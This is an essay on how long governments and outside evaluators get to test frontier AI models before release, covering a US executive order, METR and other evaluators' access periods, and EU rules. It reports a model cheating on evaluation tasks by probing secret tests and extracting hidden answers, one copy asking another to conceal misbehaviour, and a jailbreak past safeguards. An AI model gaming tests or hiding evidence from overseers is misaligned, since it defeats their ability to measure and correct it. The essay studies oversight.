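In August 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let the US AI Safety Institute, which was part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), test their models. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the institute would get access to each company's major new models "prior to and following their public release". Jackson's *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (2024) notes that the agreements were not legally binding.

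The Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In May 2026, CAISI signed similar agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. A spokesperson said in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* that CAISI had also updated the two older agreements.

By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* explains that developers often supply versions with reduced safeguards or none, so testers can measure what a model can do, not just how often it refuses. Experts from other agencies can take part, and some work can happen in classified settings.

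Neither announcement states a minimum testing period, so outsiders don't know whether CAISI can count on a month with a new model or only two days.

### What the order offers

Section 3 of the order, printed in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets out a voluntary process in three steps:

1. While a model is under development, the company can ask whether it counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides this, using a classified test of hacking ability.
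2. If the model qualifies, the company can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
3. The company and the government choose those partners together. They get the model early so that they can use it to protect critical infrastructure.

Under the order, the 30 days end when the first trusted partners get the model. News reports, such as Engadget's *OpenAI gets permission to roll out GPT-5.6 to the public*, often incorrectly describe them as ending with the public release. If the government receives a model on September 1, the partners on October 1 and the public on October 15, the government has 30 days before the partners get access and 44 before the public does, rather than the 30 in total that those reports imply. The order sets no interval between the partners' access and the public's, so the extra 14 days in this example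 could also be a single day.

The words "up to" matter even more, because they make 30 days a maximum. Anthropic's customers can normally count on 60 days' notice of a retirement, but a company that gave the government one day with a new model would still meet the order's terms.

The order also gives the government no power to delay a release if testers find a problem, and it expressly rules out mandatory licensing or preclearance. Just Security argued that the president could not lawfully have imposed a permit system without authority from an existing statute or a new one. The government did have other powers, such as the export controls it used against Fable 5.

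Finally, only hacking ability determines which models qualify. A model that was unusually good at encouraging delusions would not qualify on that ground.

### Ninety days, thirty or fourteen

Trump had planned to sign an almost identical order on May 21 but called off the signing hours beforehand. That draft, which appears in full in Gizmodo's *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet*, allowed a window of up to 90 days, also before release to "other trusted partners".

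*Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) reports that David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, Elon Musk and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had phoned to object. Sacks reportedly feared that voluntary vetting would work like a licence and slow releases, and that a later administration could make it compulsory. Trump told reporters that he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead over China. OpenAI and Anthropic had indicated that they supported the voluntary system. Another explanation, which Gizmodo attributes to Politico, is that too few chief executives could come to the ceremony.

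Twelve days later Trump signed the version with the 30-day window. Some industry officials had pushed for 14 days, according to BGR, a lobbying firm that compared the two texts. The only other notable change it found was the addition of the commerce secretary to the consultations. BGR's Sean Cooksey, a former counsel to Vice President Vance, called the shorter window a minor win for the industry.

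These arguments were about China, licensing and speed. None of the reported objections concerned how long it takes to test a model, and neither version of the order explains the length of its testing window. A former official quoted in CyberScoop's *Trump postpones executive order focused on AI security* said that agencies had relied on a lot of "hand holding" from the companies in earlier evaluations and now felt ready to examine a model by themselves. This is a reason to want more time, but the official didn't say how much. The James Madison Institute, a think tank, relayed a proposal by Dean Ball and Kevin Frazier that companies share models with CAISI "a few weeks" before public release, so that the government could identify threats and coordinate a response.

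The Fable 5 episode allows a rough check of the 14-, 30- and 90-day windows. When the model returned after an 18-day suspension, Anthropic had a new classifier in service against Amazon's jailbreak. If fixing a serious flaw takes 18 days, a 30-day window leaves 12 days to get access, run the tests and interpret them. A 14-day window is too short for the fix even if testers find the flaw on the first day. A 90-day window would allow three rounds of testing and fixing, so testers could also check the fixes. The 18 days are only a guide, because they included negotiations with the government and a flaw that required retraining the model could take longer to fix.

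### GPT-5.6 as the first trial

The order gave officials 60 days to design the process. OpenAI had its next model family, GPT-5.6, ready before they finished.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Before June 12 | OpenAI starts working with the administration on the release |
| June 24 | Sam Altman discusses the model with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick |
| June 26 | OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners |
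| July 7 | News breaks of a government "green light"; OpenAI announces a launch date |
| July 9 | General release |

Two White House offices had asked OpenAI to limit the launch. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before release. A source said the model had "Mythos-like" abilities and that Lutnick wanted every relevant part of the government to have tested and approved it.

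About 20 organisations got access on June 26, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. The Next Web (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that the government was approving them customer by customer. OpenAI described a looser process to Roytburg and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, in which it shared names and the government gave feedback.

The general release came 13 days after the partners got the model on June 26. The order's window would have ended when the partners got the model, so Engadget's observation that the 13-day wait was shorter than 30 days is misleading. The order makes no provision for an additional wait between release to partners and release to the public.

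It is unclear how long the government had the model before June 26. OpenAI wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that it had "previewed our plans and the models' capabilities", which could mean anything from a demonstration to full access. If agencies were already testing the model on June 11, they had it at least 15 days before the partners and at least 28 days before the public.

#### Whether OpenAI needed permission

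Axios' *Scoop* reported that the administration had cleared the broad launch after further testing by CAISI. OpenAI had sent technical experts to Washington, where they stayed to answer questions. A White House official disputed the report, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that the timing and scope of releases "rest entirely with the companies".

The official was right that the order did not oblige OpenAI to wait. But the Commerce Department had driven Fable 5 off the market two weeks before the preview, and OpenAI could reasonably fear the same treatment if it refused. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* reports that Altman called the limited launch "bad news" and wrote that OpenAI had planned to open access to everyone that day. OpenAI postponed its planned launch at the government's request, objected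 in public and then launched two days after the reported clearance, much as it would have done if it had needed a licence.

Critics at the liberal Center for American Progress and the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation agree on this point. On the day of the limited launch, the foundation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had already described the programme as involuntary preapproval.

#### What customers learned

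The partners had 13 days to try GPT-5.6 before everyone else. Other customers learned on June 26 that it was coming, what it would cost and how it had scored on some tests, but they couldn't test it themselves. They learned the launch date two days in advance. OpenAI's human testers kept looking for weaknesses during the preview. The Axios report doesn't cover what CAISI found or whether OpenAI changed the model as a result, so outsiders can't judge from it whether the wait was worthwhile.

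### The unpublished framework

The administration met its August 1 deadline, Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done*. An official announced that the tests were ready but did not immediately explain what they would measure or how the government would report the results, according to *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026). On August 4, White House staff walked a group of companies through the framework. Three sources told Axios that there were no plans to publish it (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*).

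*Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) gives the fullest account of the framework's contents, based on press reports and a person familiar with the briefing. The framework reportedly applies to closed models that are "state-of-the-art" and pose a "national-security risk", without clearly defining either term. Officials from several agencies review the model, hold it in a high-security environment, and log who uses it.

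Models with downloadable weights appear to fall outside the framework. This is odd from a safety point of view, because testing before release matters most for these models. OpenAI can withdraw a hosted model in an evening, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, but nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have copied. A voluntary American process could do little about Chinese developers, who make the strongest downloadable models, but it could have included American developers.

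#### Near-final models

Officials reportedly asked companies to submit models as close to launch-ready as possible, rather than early checkpoints (copies saved partway through development). If testers examine the version that the public will get, with its filters and system prompt, their findings apply to the product. The findings of most published safety tests are not tied to the released product in this way.

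The disadvantage of testing a near-final model is that it arrives late in development. By then the company has probably set a launch date, and although it can adjust a filter in a couple of weeks, it may need months to remove an ability from the weights. If it makes a large change, the government has tested a version that nobody will use and should test again. A company could avoid much of this by supplying an early checkpoint for testing the model's abilities, then the final version for testing its safeguards. An early checkpoint can be less capable than the finished model, so testers would have to repeat the most important measurements on the final version.

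#### The fight over publication

The White House still had not released the framework when CBS News reported on it on September 10. That month, Stan (2026) wrote in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that a coalition from the left and right wanted it published, and that the White House had largely left open-source developers out of the preview. In mid-October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models the framework covers, who may read it, and whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

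The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets people request government records, and reached an agreement with the administration in September. But by early November, the Office of the National Cyber Director had declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

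There is a good case for keeping the hacking tests secret, since a developer who knew the questions could train a model to fail them and escape review. The order classifies that part. It does not require secrecy for the rest of the framework, and the government could publish a good deal without helping attackers or rivals:

- which released models went through the review, identified by snapshot
- how many days testers had with each
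- whether the developer changed anything because of the findings
- how the government chooses trusted partners, and who they are

Without this information, the public can't tell a model that the NSA examined for 30 days from one that nobody in government has examined. The review may still make people safer, but they have to trust that it does. The secrecy also makes favouritism hard to detect. The Center for American Progress gives the hypothetical example of an administration that secretly grants one political party, but not the other, early access before an election.

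### What a delay costs and what it buys

OpenAI objected that the GPT-5.6 arrangement kept the best tools from the people who needed them, including those who defend computer systems. The consultancy Stratfor warned in *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) that such limits could slow American innovation and benefit Chinese competitors.

A delay is worth its cost if

chance that testing prevents a harm × size of the harm > days of delay × value lost per day.

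Suppose, with invented figures, that a new model is worth $10 million a day more to its users than their current model. A 13-day delay then costs them $130 million. If the extra testing has a one in 100 chance of preventing a major cyberattack, the delay is worthwhile only if the attack would have done more than $13 billion of damage. If the chance is one in ten, that threshold falls to $1.3 billion.

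The answer therefore depends heavily on how often government testers find something serious that the company missed. CAISI could provide a much better estimate by publishing how many of its 40-odd evaluations led a developer to change a model or its safeguards. If the number is close to zero, the industry's case for 14 days or fewer becomes much stronger, unless the tests were too short to find anything.

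The value lost per day is easy to overstate, because users waiting for GPT-5.6 still had GPT-5.5 and lost only the difference between the two. Testing can also delay a release by fewer days than it takes, because the government can work while the company finishes its own checks. The trusted-partner stage is meant to give defenders a head start, which partly answers OpenAI's objection. But 20 organisations are very few, and the order names rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities among those that may need advanced models to protect themselves.

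The argument about China is weaker than it first appears when the delay is short and fixed. A company that holds back every model for 13 days releases each one 13 days late, but the delays don't add up, because its engineers can work on the next model in the meantime.

This could change if, as reported, the framework limits employees' access to their company's model while the government reviews it. AI companies use their newest models to write code and do research, so a month without the best one could slow development of the next. But unreleased models have already done harm from inside a company. Nolan notes that one played a part in the break-ins by OpenAI's agents in summer 2026. A window that didn't restrict employees' access would slow development less but wouldn't reduce that risk.

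A delay can also shorten the time dependent users have to compare an old model with its replacement. Suppose a provider plans to release the replacement 30 days before it retires the old model, and the government's review delays the release by 13 days. The hypothetical clinic then has 17 days to do 18 days of work. The provider can prevent this by also postponing the retirement by 13 days.

### Changes after release

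The order applies to models "under development" and doesn't mention updates to models already in use. A heavily retrained version might count as a new model, but the order doesn't define how much has to change. On August 6, 28 days after the general release of GPT-5.6, OpenAI changed how the Sol model answered paying users in ChatGPT. The change was probably harmless, but the order didn't call for OpenAI to notify the government beforehand.

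Changes to safeguards could matter more. Fable 5's filters, for example, are the main thing keeping the public from using its full hacking ability. If Anthropic loosened one of them, users could gain dangerous help even though the NSA would have no new model to examine. Government testing would also have missed the accidental changes of 2025, as well as GPT-4o's flattery, which had nothing to do with hacking.

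CAISI's agreements go further by including access after release. Data & Society's *Our Statement on the White House’s New Approach to AI Oversight* quotes a CAISI report that calls post-deployment monitoring "a crucial practice", and argues that testing a few models in a laboratory can't replace it. But NIST's announcements mention no duty for companies to tell CAISI when they change a model. Without one, CAISI may have to detect changes by querying the model, as any outsider would.

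Outside auditors might fill part of the gap. In September, leading AI companies signed a nonbinding accord with the White House. On December 3 the two sides set deadlines for four of its goals, including hiring external safety auditors by the end of the month, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026).

An auditor inside a company could see a planned change before outsiders can test for it. Whether the new auditors will see such changes depends on their contracts. These could require a company to tell its auditor before it retrains a released model or loosens a safeguard, and to keep the old version running until the auditor has compared it with the new one.

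## How much time outside evaluators get and what they can find in it

The US order allows 30 days, which is longer than most outside evaluators get. Nonprofits and government institutes have tested leading models before release since 2023, and recently they have usually had between three days and three weeks. That is enough time to run existing tests, but rarely enough to design new ones. If evaluators find a serious fault, the developer may have less than a week to fix it before the planned launch.

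Besides CAISI, four evaluators do much of this work. The UK AI Security Institute tests models' capabilities and assesses the risk of misuse. METR, a nonprofit, measures how much AI systems can do without human help. Apollo Research looks for deceptive behaviour, and SecureBio tests whether models could help someone cause a biological disaster.

### Access periods in 2025 and 2026

The table draws on METR's own reports and on *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, which quotes system cards and other documents. For the latter, miclchen collected the quotations with the help of an AI model and spot-checked them. Many developers disclose no testing period, so these cases may not be typical.

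| Model and release | Evaluator | Time | Access and limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days | An earlier checkpoint and some of OpenAI's own results; METR ran only preliminary tests |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks | Access began 4 weeks before release; METR did not assess misuse or whether the model's aims were safe |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK institute | Less than a week | An early snapshot; Anthropic admitted "fairly short notice" |
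| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks | Two checkpoints with visible reasoning; METR did not verify OpenAI's assurances |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK institute | 8 days | Testing began 11 days before release |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | CAISI | 1 week | Included at least two or three days of attempts to break the model's safeguards |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK institute | 3 working days | CAISI had a week |
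| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Apollo | Less than 12 days | Two checkpoints; Apollo gave no formal assessment |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days | Two checkpoints, tested on biology |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | METR | Not stated | The final checkpoint, a version without the usual safeguards, and raw reasoning; METR got no reliable measurement |

The UK institute's time with Anthropic's Opus models fell from eight days to three working days in under three months. By contrast, OpenAI gave outside experts early versions of GPT-4o about ten weeks before its launch in May 2024. But according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), outsiders have rarely had access to a model more than a few weeks before launch.

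Documents can give different periods for the same evaluation. OpenAI's system card for o3 and o4-mini put METR's evaluation at 15 days, while METR wrote that it took three weeks. An evaluator may also lose some of the period before it can start. The UK institute received Claude Sonnet 4.5 exactly seven days before launch, but *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) put the institute's evaluation time at less than a week.

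### What fills the days

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, which is how long a human expert needs for tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. A model with a two-hour time horizon succeeds on about half of the software tasks that take an expert two hours, though the model itself may need only a few minutes.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how the organisation measures these time horizons. Staff first set up secure access to the new model and fix any problems with its interface. They then choose and adjust the software that gives the model tools and manages its steps, aiming for its best performance on a small practice set of tasks. Without this stage, they could mistake a badly configured model for a weak one.

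Next they run the main set, with six attempts at each task and about 1,000 in all. This should take about a day, but the software often breaks or a task needs fixing, and staff have to restart some runs. Finally, several people review the attempts in which the model may have cheated. The whole process usually takes at least one to two weeks.

Human review can change the result considerably. When METR tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model, an automatic monitor flagged 27 of 385 attempts as possible cheating, and reviewers confirmed 14. Scoring those 14 as failures reduced the estimated time horizon from about 3 hours 48 minutes to 2 hours 45 minutes. METR also gave the model two projects that would take a skilled programmer more than 20 hours each, and people had to grade those by hand.

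METR's diary of that evaluation shows how a two-week evaluation can leave much less time for usable tests. METR received an early checkpoint on November 4, 2025, and another on November 7. It got answers to its most important questions about the model's training on November 10, and learned the next day that the second checkpoint was final. On November 12 it learned that a bug might have affected that checkpoint and that it should ideally rerun its tests. It sent OpenAI a preliminary report on November 14 and published the final version on November 19. All its published results for the finished model date from after the bug warning, so METR had at most a week to collect them, and only two days before the preliminary report.

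The developer then needs time to respond. METR got its first GPT-5 checkpoint on July 10, 2025, and shared preliminary results on August 1, six days before release. Six days might be enough to adjust a filter, but after Amazon's researchers found a way past Fable 5's safeguards in June 2026, the model was offline for 18 days before it returned with a new classifier. If METR had found something similar in GPT-5, OpenAI would probably have had to postpone the launch or release the model with a known fault.

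#### What a short window leaves out

Charnock and colleagues argue that evaluators with one to three weeks can often find only obvious weaknesses. In that time, evaluators can use public benchmarks and familiar attacks, but usually can't invent a new test, build special software for it or repeat a test that failed.

Apollo received checkpoints of Claude Opus 4.6 on January 24 and 26, 2026, and the model came out on February 5. Apollo expected the experiments it needed to take a long time to develop, and decided not to give a formal assessment. Declining was more useful to readers than a reassuring verdict based on weak tests, but it left the public without Apollo's view of the model on launch day.

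### Faults found before and after launch

Government testers have helped companies improve their safeguards. According to Charnock and colleagues, OpenAI and Anthropic gave the British and American institutes several versions of their safety classifiers, along with details such as how the classifiers worked and their known weaknesses, so the testers could look for others. A classifier is separate from the model, so a company can start this kind of work before the model is finished and doesn't have to fit it into the last week before launch.

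Outsiders found a fault in Fable 5 only after its launch. The UK institute had examined the model's safeguards beforehand, but Amazon's jailbreak became known within two days of the public release. More time might have helped the institute find it, but more testers might have helped just as much, since a public launch lets thousands of people try their own ideas at once. Earlier testers might also have seen the behaviour and thought it unimportant, because other models could apparently do much the same.

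Longer access before GPT-4o's launch in 2024 would have done nothing about its flattery, which arrived with the update of April 2025.

Some of the most useful evidence before a launch comes from a company's own staff using the model. While METR was evaluating GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI told it about incidents that the company's internal monitoring had found. In some of them, the model had tried to have another copy of itself conceal evidence of misbehaviour. An outside tester might not see such behaviour in a week of standard tasks.

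### GPT-5.6 and the limits of extra time

OpenAI gave METR relatively good access to GPT-5.6 Sol, but METR still couldn't measure how capable the model was. On June 26, 2026, the day OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol to its first partners, METR (2026) reported three very different estimates of the model's time horizon.

| How METR counted cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
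| As failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had tested with the same basic agent software. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to learn about the secret tests that would decide its score. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

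The estimates differ so much because of how METR calculates a time horizon. It fits a curve to the model's success rate on tasks of different lengths and finds the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. On this curve, the odds of success fall by the same factor each time the task length doubles.

Suppose a model succeeds on 90% of one-hour tasks, or odds of 9 to 1, and on 45% of 16-hour tasks. The curve crosses 50% at about 13 hours. Now suppose the model also passed another 30% of the 16-hour tasks by cheating, and the evaluator counts those as successes. The success rate at 16 hours becomes 75%, or odds of 3 to 1. Multiplying the task length by 16 has divided the odds by three, so on the curve, multiplying it by 16 again brings the odds to even, or 50%. The time horizon is then 16 × 16 = 256 hours, far longer than any task in the example.

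METR considers its measurements unreliable above 16 hours because it has too few long tasks. With extra weeks, it could have rewritten the task instructions and repeated the runs, since it believes that wording affects how often a model cheats. But it would still have needed longer tasks, which are slow to make. METR usually measures a task's length by paying experts to complete it. A 100-hour task would take each expert about two and a half working weeks, which is too long for most launch windows, so evaluators have to build such tasks between launches.

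METR therefore relied on other evidence, including benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI progress. It concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models at software and research tasks and would not fully automate AI research. This judgement is plausible, but some of the evidence for it came from the company being evaluated.

#### Forecasts and inside information

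METR can do some of its work before a new model exists. In its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR projected OpenAI's progress over the following six months and estimated a worst-case time horizon of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. It judged that models with time horizons below 20 hours would be unlikely to pose the catastrophic risks it was studying. If a new model falls within such a forecast, evaluators can spend their limited time checking for surprises.

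The forecast was less helpful for GPT-5.6 Sol, which came out two months after the forecast period ended. A time horizon of 11.3 hours would have roughly matched the forecast, while 71 or 270 hours would have been far above it. METR couldn't use the forecast to decide how to count the cheating.

Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, however long it lasts. METR found it reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly enough for OpenAI to notice. If a future model misbehaves less, outsiders will need to know whether it has improved or has learned to hide its actions. METR thinks ordinary testing before release cannot establish this, because evaluators would need deep access to the company's internal systems.

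METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* proposes studying companies' internal incidents and whether their AI agents could do serious harm without getting caught. It lists two earlier risk assessment exercises, which ran from February to March and from August to October 2026. Evaluators can continue this kind of work between launches, so they don't have to finish it in the days before a release.

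More time also wouldn't make evaluators more independent. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI reviewed METR's GPT-5.6 report before publication. METR didn't change its conclusions as a result, but OpenAI had the legal right to block any that depended on private information. METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

### Testing in America first

On September 22, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later, Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to withhold new models from the UK AI Security Institute until the US government had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) attributes the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director and notes that a British official confirmed the report. A US official said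 the government wanted to secure American systems before companies shared the models with partners.

Anthropic had already withheld another model, Mythos 5.1, from the institute and offered it only to a group of US organisations. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, counted the September 22 release as the second time in a month that Anthropic hadn't submitted a model. Kelly also wrote that the institute wouldn't get to test the new models, whereas Politico described only a delay. METR, an American organisation, did evaluate Opus 5.5 in partnership with Anthropic, and its report is dated the day of the release.

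The Telegraph reported on October 11 that the White House had soon reversed the request. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), which carried Reuters' account, said the administration and the two companies had not immediately responded to questions. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, called the change a big win for Britain. According to the Telegraph, American companies have been free since October to share models with the institute before release. They don't have to, and the reversal came with no reported minimum number of days.

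The American request had a reasonable purpose. If a model can find flaws in software that US agencies use, officials will want to fix them before more people have the model. Each additional tester also adds some risk of a leak. But the UK institute had been testing unreleased models for years, and the two governments had already worked together on a joint test of OpenAI's o1 model, published in December 2024.

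#### How a queue uses up the time

When one tester has to wait for another, and the launch date stays the same,

later tester's time = days until launch − earlier tester's time − developer's time to respond.

Suppose a developer has a nearly finished model 28 days before launch and, like OpenAI with GPT-5, keeps the last six days to respond to the results.

| Arrangement | US testers | UK testers |
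|---|---|---|
| Both start at once | 22 days | 22 days |
| US testers go first, for two weeks | 14 days | 8 days |
| US testers go first, for three weeks | 21 days | 1 day |
| US testers take two weeks, then the developer spends a week on a fix | 14 days | 1 day |

A queue also makes it less likely that anyone will find a given fault. Suppose each team has the same small chance of finding it each day, which gives it a 60% chance over 22 days. If both teams work for all 22 days, the chance that at least one finds the fault is 1 − 0.4 × 0.4, or 84%. If they split the 22 days between them, the chance is 60%, the same as with a single team. The loss could be larger if the second team has skills that the first lacks.

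Waiting may give the second team a version closer to the final product, and the team can avoid repeating work if the first team shares its findings. These advantages don't help much if the second team has only one day left.

The release of GPT-5.6 suggests how this might work under the US order. If the UK institute had started when the trusted partners did, it would have had 13 days before the public release. That is about enough for one METR-style evaluation, but it would have left OpenAI little time to act on the results. To protect the later tester, a developer could promise each tester a minimum number of days and postpone the launch if the first tester runs late.

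### Why proposals settle on 20 business days

Two documents from 2025 suggest the same minimum of 20 business days. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI gives this as an example of an appropriate period for most types of serious risk and most testing methods. Charnock and colleagues overstate this by calling it a requirement. The other document is AEF-1, a standard from a group of evaluators called the AI Evaluator Forum. As quoted by miclchen, it states that evaluators often need at least 20 business days for "substantially novel systems".

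The European minimum of 20 business days is four weeks, close to the American maximum of 30 days. Of the evaluations in the table, only METR's work on GPT-5 came near the European figure. METR got access exactly 20 business days before the release and shared preliminary results on the 17th.

Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access:

- At the first level, evaluators can question the model, see its reasoning and switch off its filters. They get at least 20 business days.
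- At the second, they can also retrain the model on their own data and see the probabilities behind its answers. The minimum is again 20 business days.
- At the third, they can examine and change the model's internal calculations, and they get more than 20 business days.

As of January 2026, no outside evaluator appeared to have had the third kind of access to a closed model. Deeper access can partly make up for a short evaluation period. For example, evaluators who can see probabilities need fewer answers to get a precise result. But they also need time to learn how to use the extra information, so full access for only three days is of limited use.

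The reasoning behind the 20 days is sensible but loose. Charnock and colleagues explain that evaluators have to design, adapt, debug and run their tests, without estimating how long each step takes. METR's experience allows a rough check:

| Step | Business days |
|---|---|
| One standard evaluation, from set-up to human review | 5 to 10 |
| Repeating the main tests on a changed checkpoint (a guess) | 5 |
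| Developer's response, as with GPT-5 | 4 |
| Total | 14 to 19 |

Twenty business days is therefore about right for an evaluator with its tests ready, if the model changes only once and any fault is easy to fix. That leaves one to six days for anything else. An evaluator that has to design a new measure, as Apollo would have had to for Opus 4.6, would need several more weeks. A developer whose model has a fault as hard to fix as Fable 5's would also need several more weeks.

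Longer periods also have drawbacks. The developer's staff have to support the evaluators, the release may slip, and the model may change enough in the meantime that the results no longer apply. Charnock and colleagues suggest that their first level might suit minor updates, but 20 business days seems too long for those. If a company released a new version every two months, as DeepSeek did, outsiders would be testing an unreleased version almost half the time. It would be more practical to give evaluators one or two weeks with prepared tests for a small update, and the full period for a new model or any update that behaves very differently from the old version.

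Evaluators can also disclose when they had little time for testing. SecureBio commits to publishing which versions it tested, how long it had them and whether its access was insufficient. Developers may ask it to remove confidential business information from its reports, but they can't remove unfavourable results. If every evaluator did this, readers could see whether a model had passed four weeks of testing or three days.

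## Legal duties to report new and changed models in Europe, California and New York

METR and the UK institute can test unreleased models only because developers agree to it. Laws in Europe, California and New York require some developers to report new models, and certain changes to existing ones, to a regulator or the public. But developers can usually wait until the day of release to report, which leaves outsiders no time to test beforehand.

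### What European regulators receive

The European Union's AI Act places its heaviest duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", whose abilities and reach could cause large-scale harm. The Act presumes this risk when training takes more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Under Article 52, the developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing that threshold or learning that it will. Developers plan large training runs in advance, so the Commission can hear of a model months before the public does. The notice only has to show that the model meets the threshold, so the Commission learns little from it about how the model will behave.

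The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) describes how developers can meet their safety duties. Signing is voluntary, but developers who don't sign must comply with the Act some other way. Signatories write two documents for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. One, the framework, describes how the company manages risk in general. The other, the model report, covers a single model's test results, safeguards and system prompt, and explains why the company considers the model's risks acceptable.

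| Event | What the Commission receives | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Training crosses 10²⁵ operations, or the developer learns that it will | Notice that the model exists | Two weeks |
| The company approves its framework, at least two weeks before release | The framework | Five business days |
| Release | The model report | Day of release |
| Release, if the Office accepts a delay | An interim report without delay, then the full one | Up to 15 business days late |
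| The company approves an updated report | The updated report | Five business days |

The Office accepts a delay only if it believes the company is acting in good faith. The interim report explains why the company went ahead with the public release, but the full test results can arrive three weeks later.

In the model report, the company also has to describe how it intends to develop the model over the next six months, how later versions may differ and what new safeguards it plans. A regulator could use this to prepare tests, although the description is high-level and plans change. The public gets a summary of the report only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

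Developers must also keep their documentation up to date and provide it to businesses that build on their models, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*. The Act doesn't set a notice period for changes, so a customer could receive accurate documents and still have no time to test the changed model.

The AI Office has been able to enforce these rules since August 2, 2026. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains that the office can request information, obtain access to models, order corrective measures and impose fines of up to 3% of annual turnover or €15 million. For models released before August 2025, enforcement starts a year later, according to the AI Data & Analytics Network.

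In July 2026, a set of amendments known as the AI Omnibus postponed other parts of the Act but did not change these powers. According to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* (2026), the amendments also made the Office solely responsible for overseeing products that a company builds on its own model. The same regulator can therefore investigate both OpenAI's models and ChatGPT, which matters when a fault lies in the system layer.

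### When a change requires a new report in Europe

A signatory must update its model report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" its case that the risks are acceptable. The code's examples include further training, access to new tools, more computation per answer and a serious incident.

If the company makes such a change deliberately, it must finish a full risk assessment and update the report before users get the new version. If it discovers the problem later, it has "a reasonable amount of time" to do this. Either way, it then has five business days to give the Office the approved update. A company that approves its report and releases the change on a Monday can therefore send the report the following Monday, so the Office may not hear of the change until a week after the public starts using it.

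A company also has to update the report for its most capable models at least every six months. It can skip an update if the model's abilities and tendencies haven't changed, or if it will release a more capable model within a month.

The code partly addresses Abraham and Bucknall's objection that legal duties mostly apply to the model, while users deal with a whole system. It counts a model with different safeguards as a different version, and it includes the system prompt in the report. A bigger problem is that "materially" is vague. The code gives examples but sets no measurable threshold, so the company is the first to judge whether its own change qualifies.

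#### Three European tests for a modified model

The Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) address changes to models. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) interprets them to mean that a developer's later work on its own model never creates a new model, however much the behaviour changes. The developer's existing duties continue, but it doesn't have to send the Commission a second Article 52 notice.

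A different test applies to a company that retrains somebody else's model. It becomes the provider of a new model if the retraining uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original. If the original took 3 × 10²⁵ operations, the threshold is 10²⁵. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, so fine-tuning a model with 100 billion parameters on 10,000 examples of 1,000 tokens each takes about 6 × 10¹⁸ operations, less than a millionth of the threshold.

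Such a small amount of training can still matter. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) reports that institutions have materially changed a model's capabilities with modest data and far less than a third of the original computation. A threshold based on computation is easy to check, but it doesn't measure how much a change affected the model.

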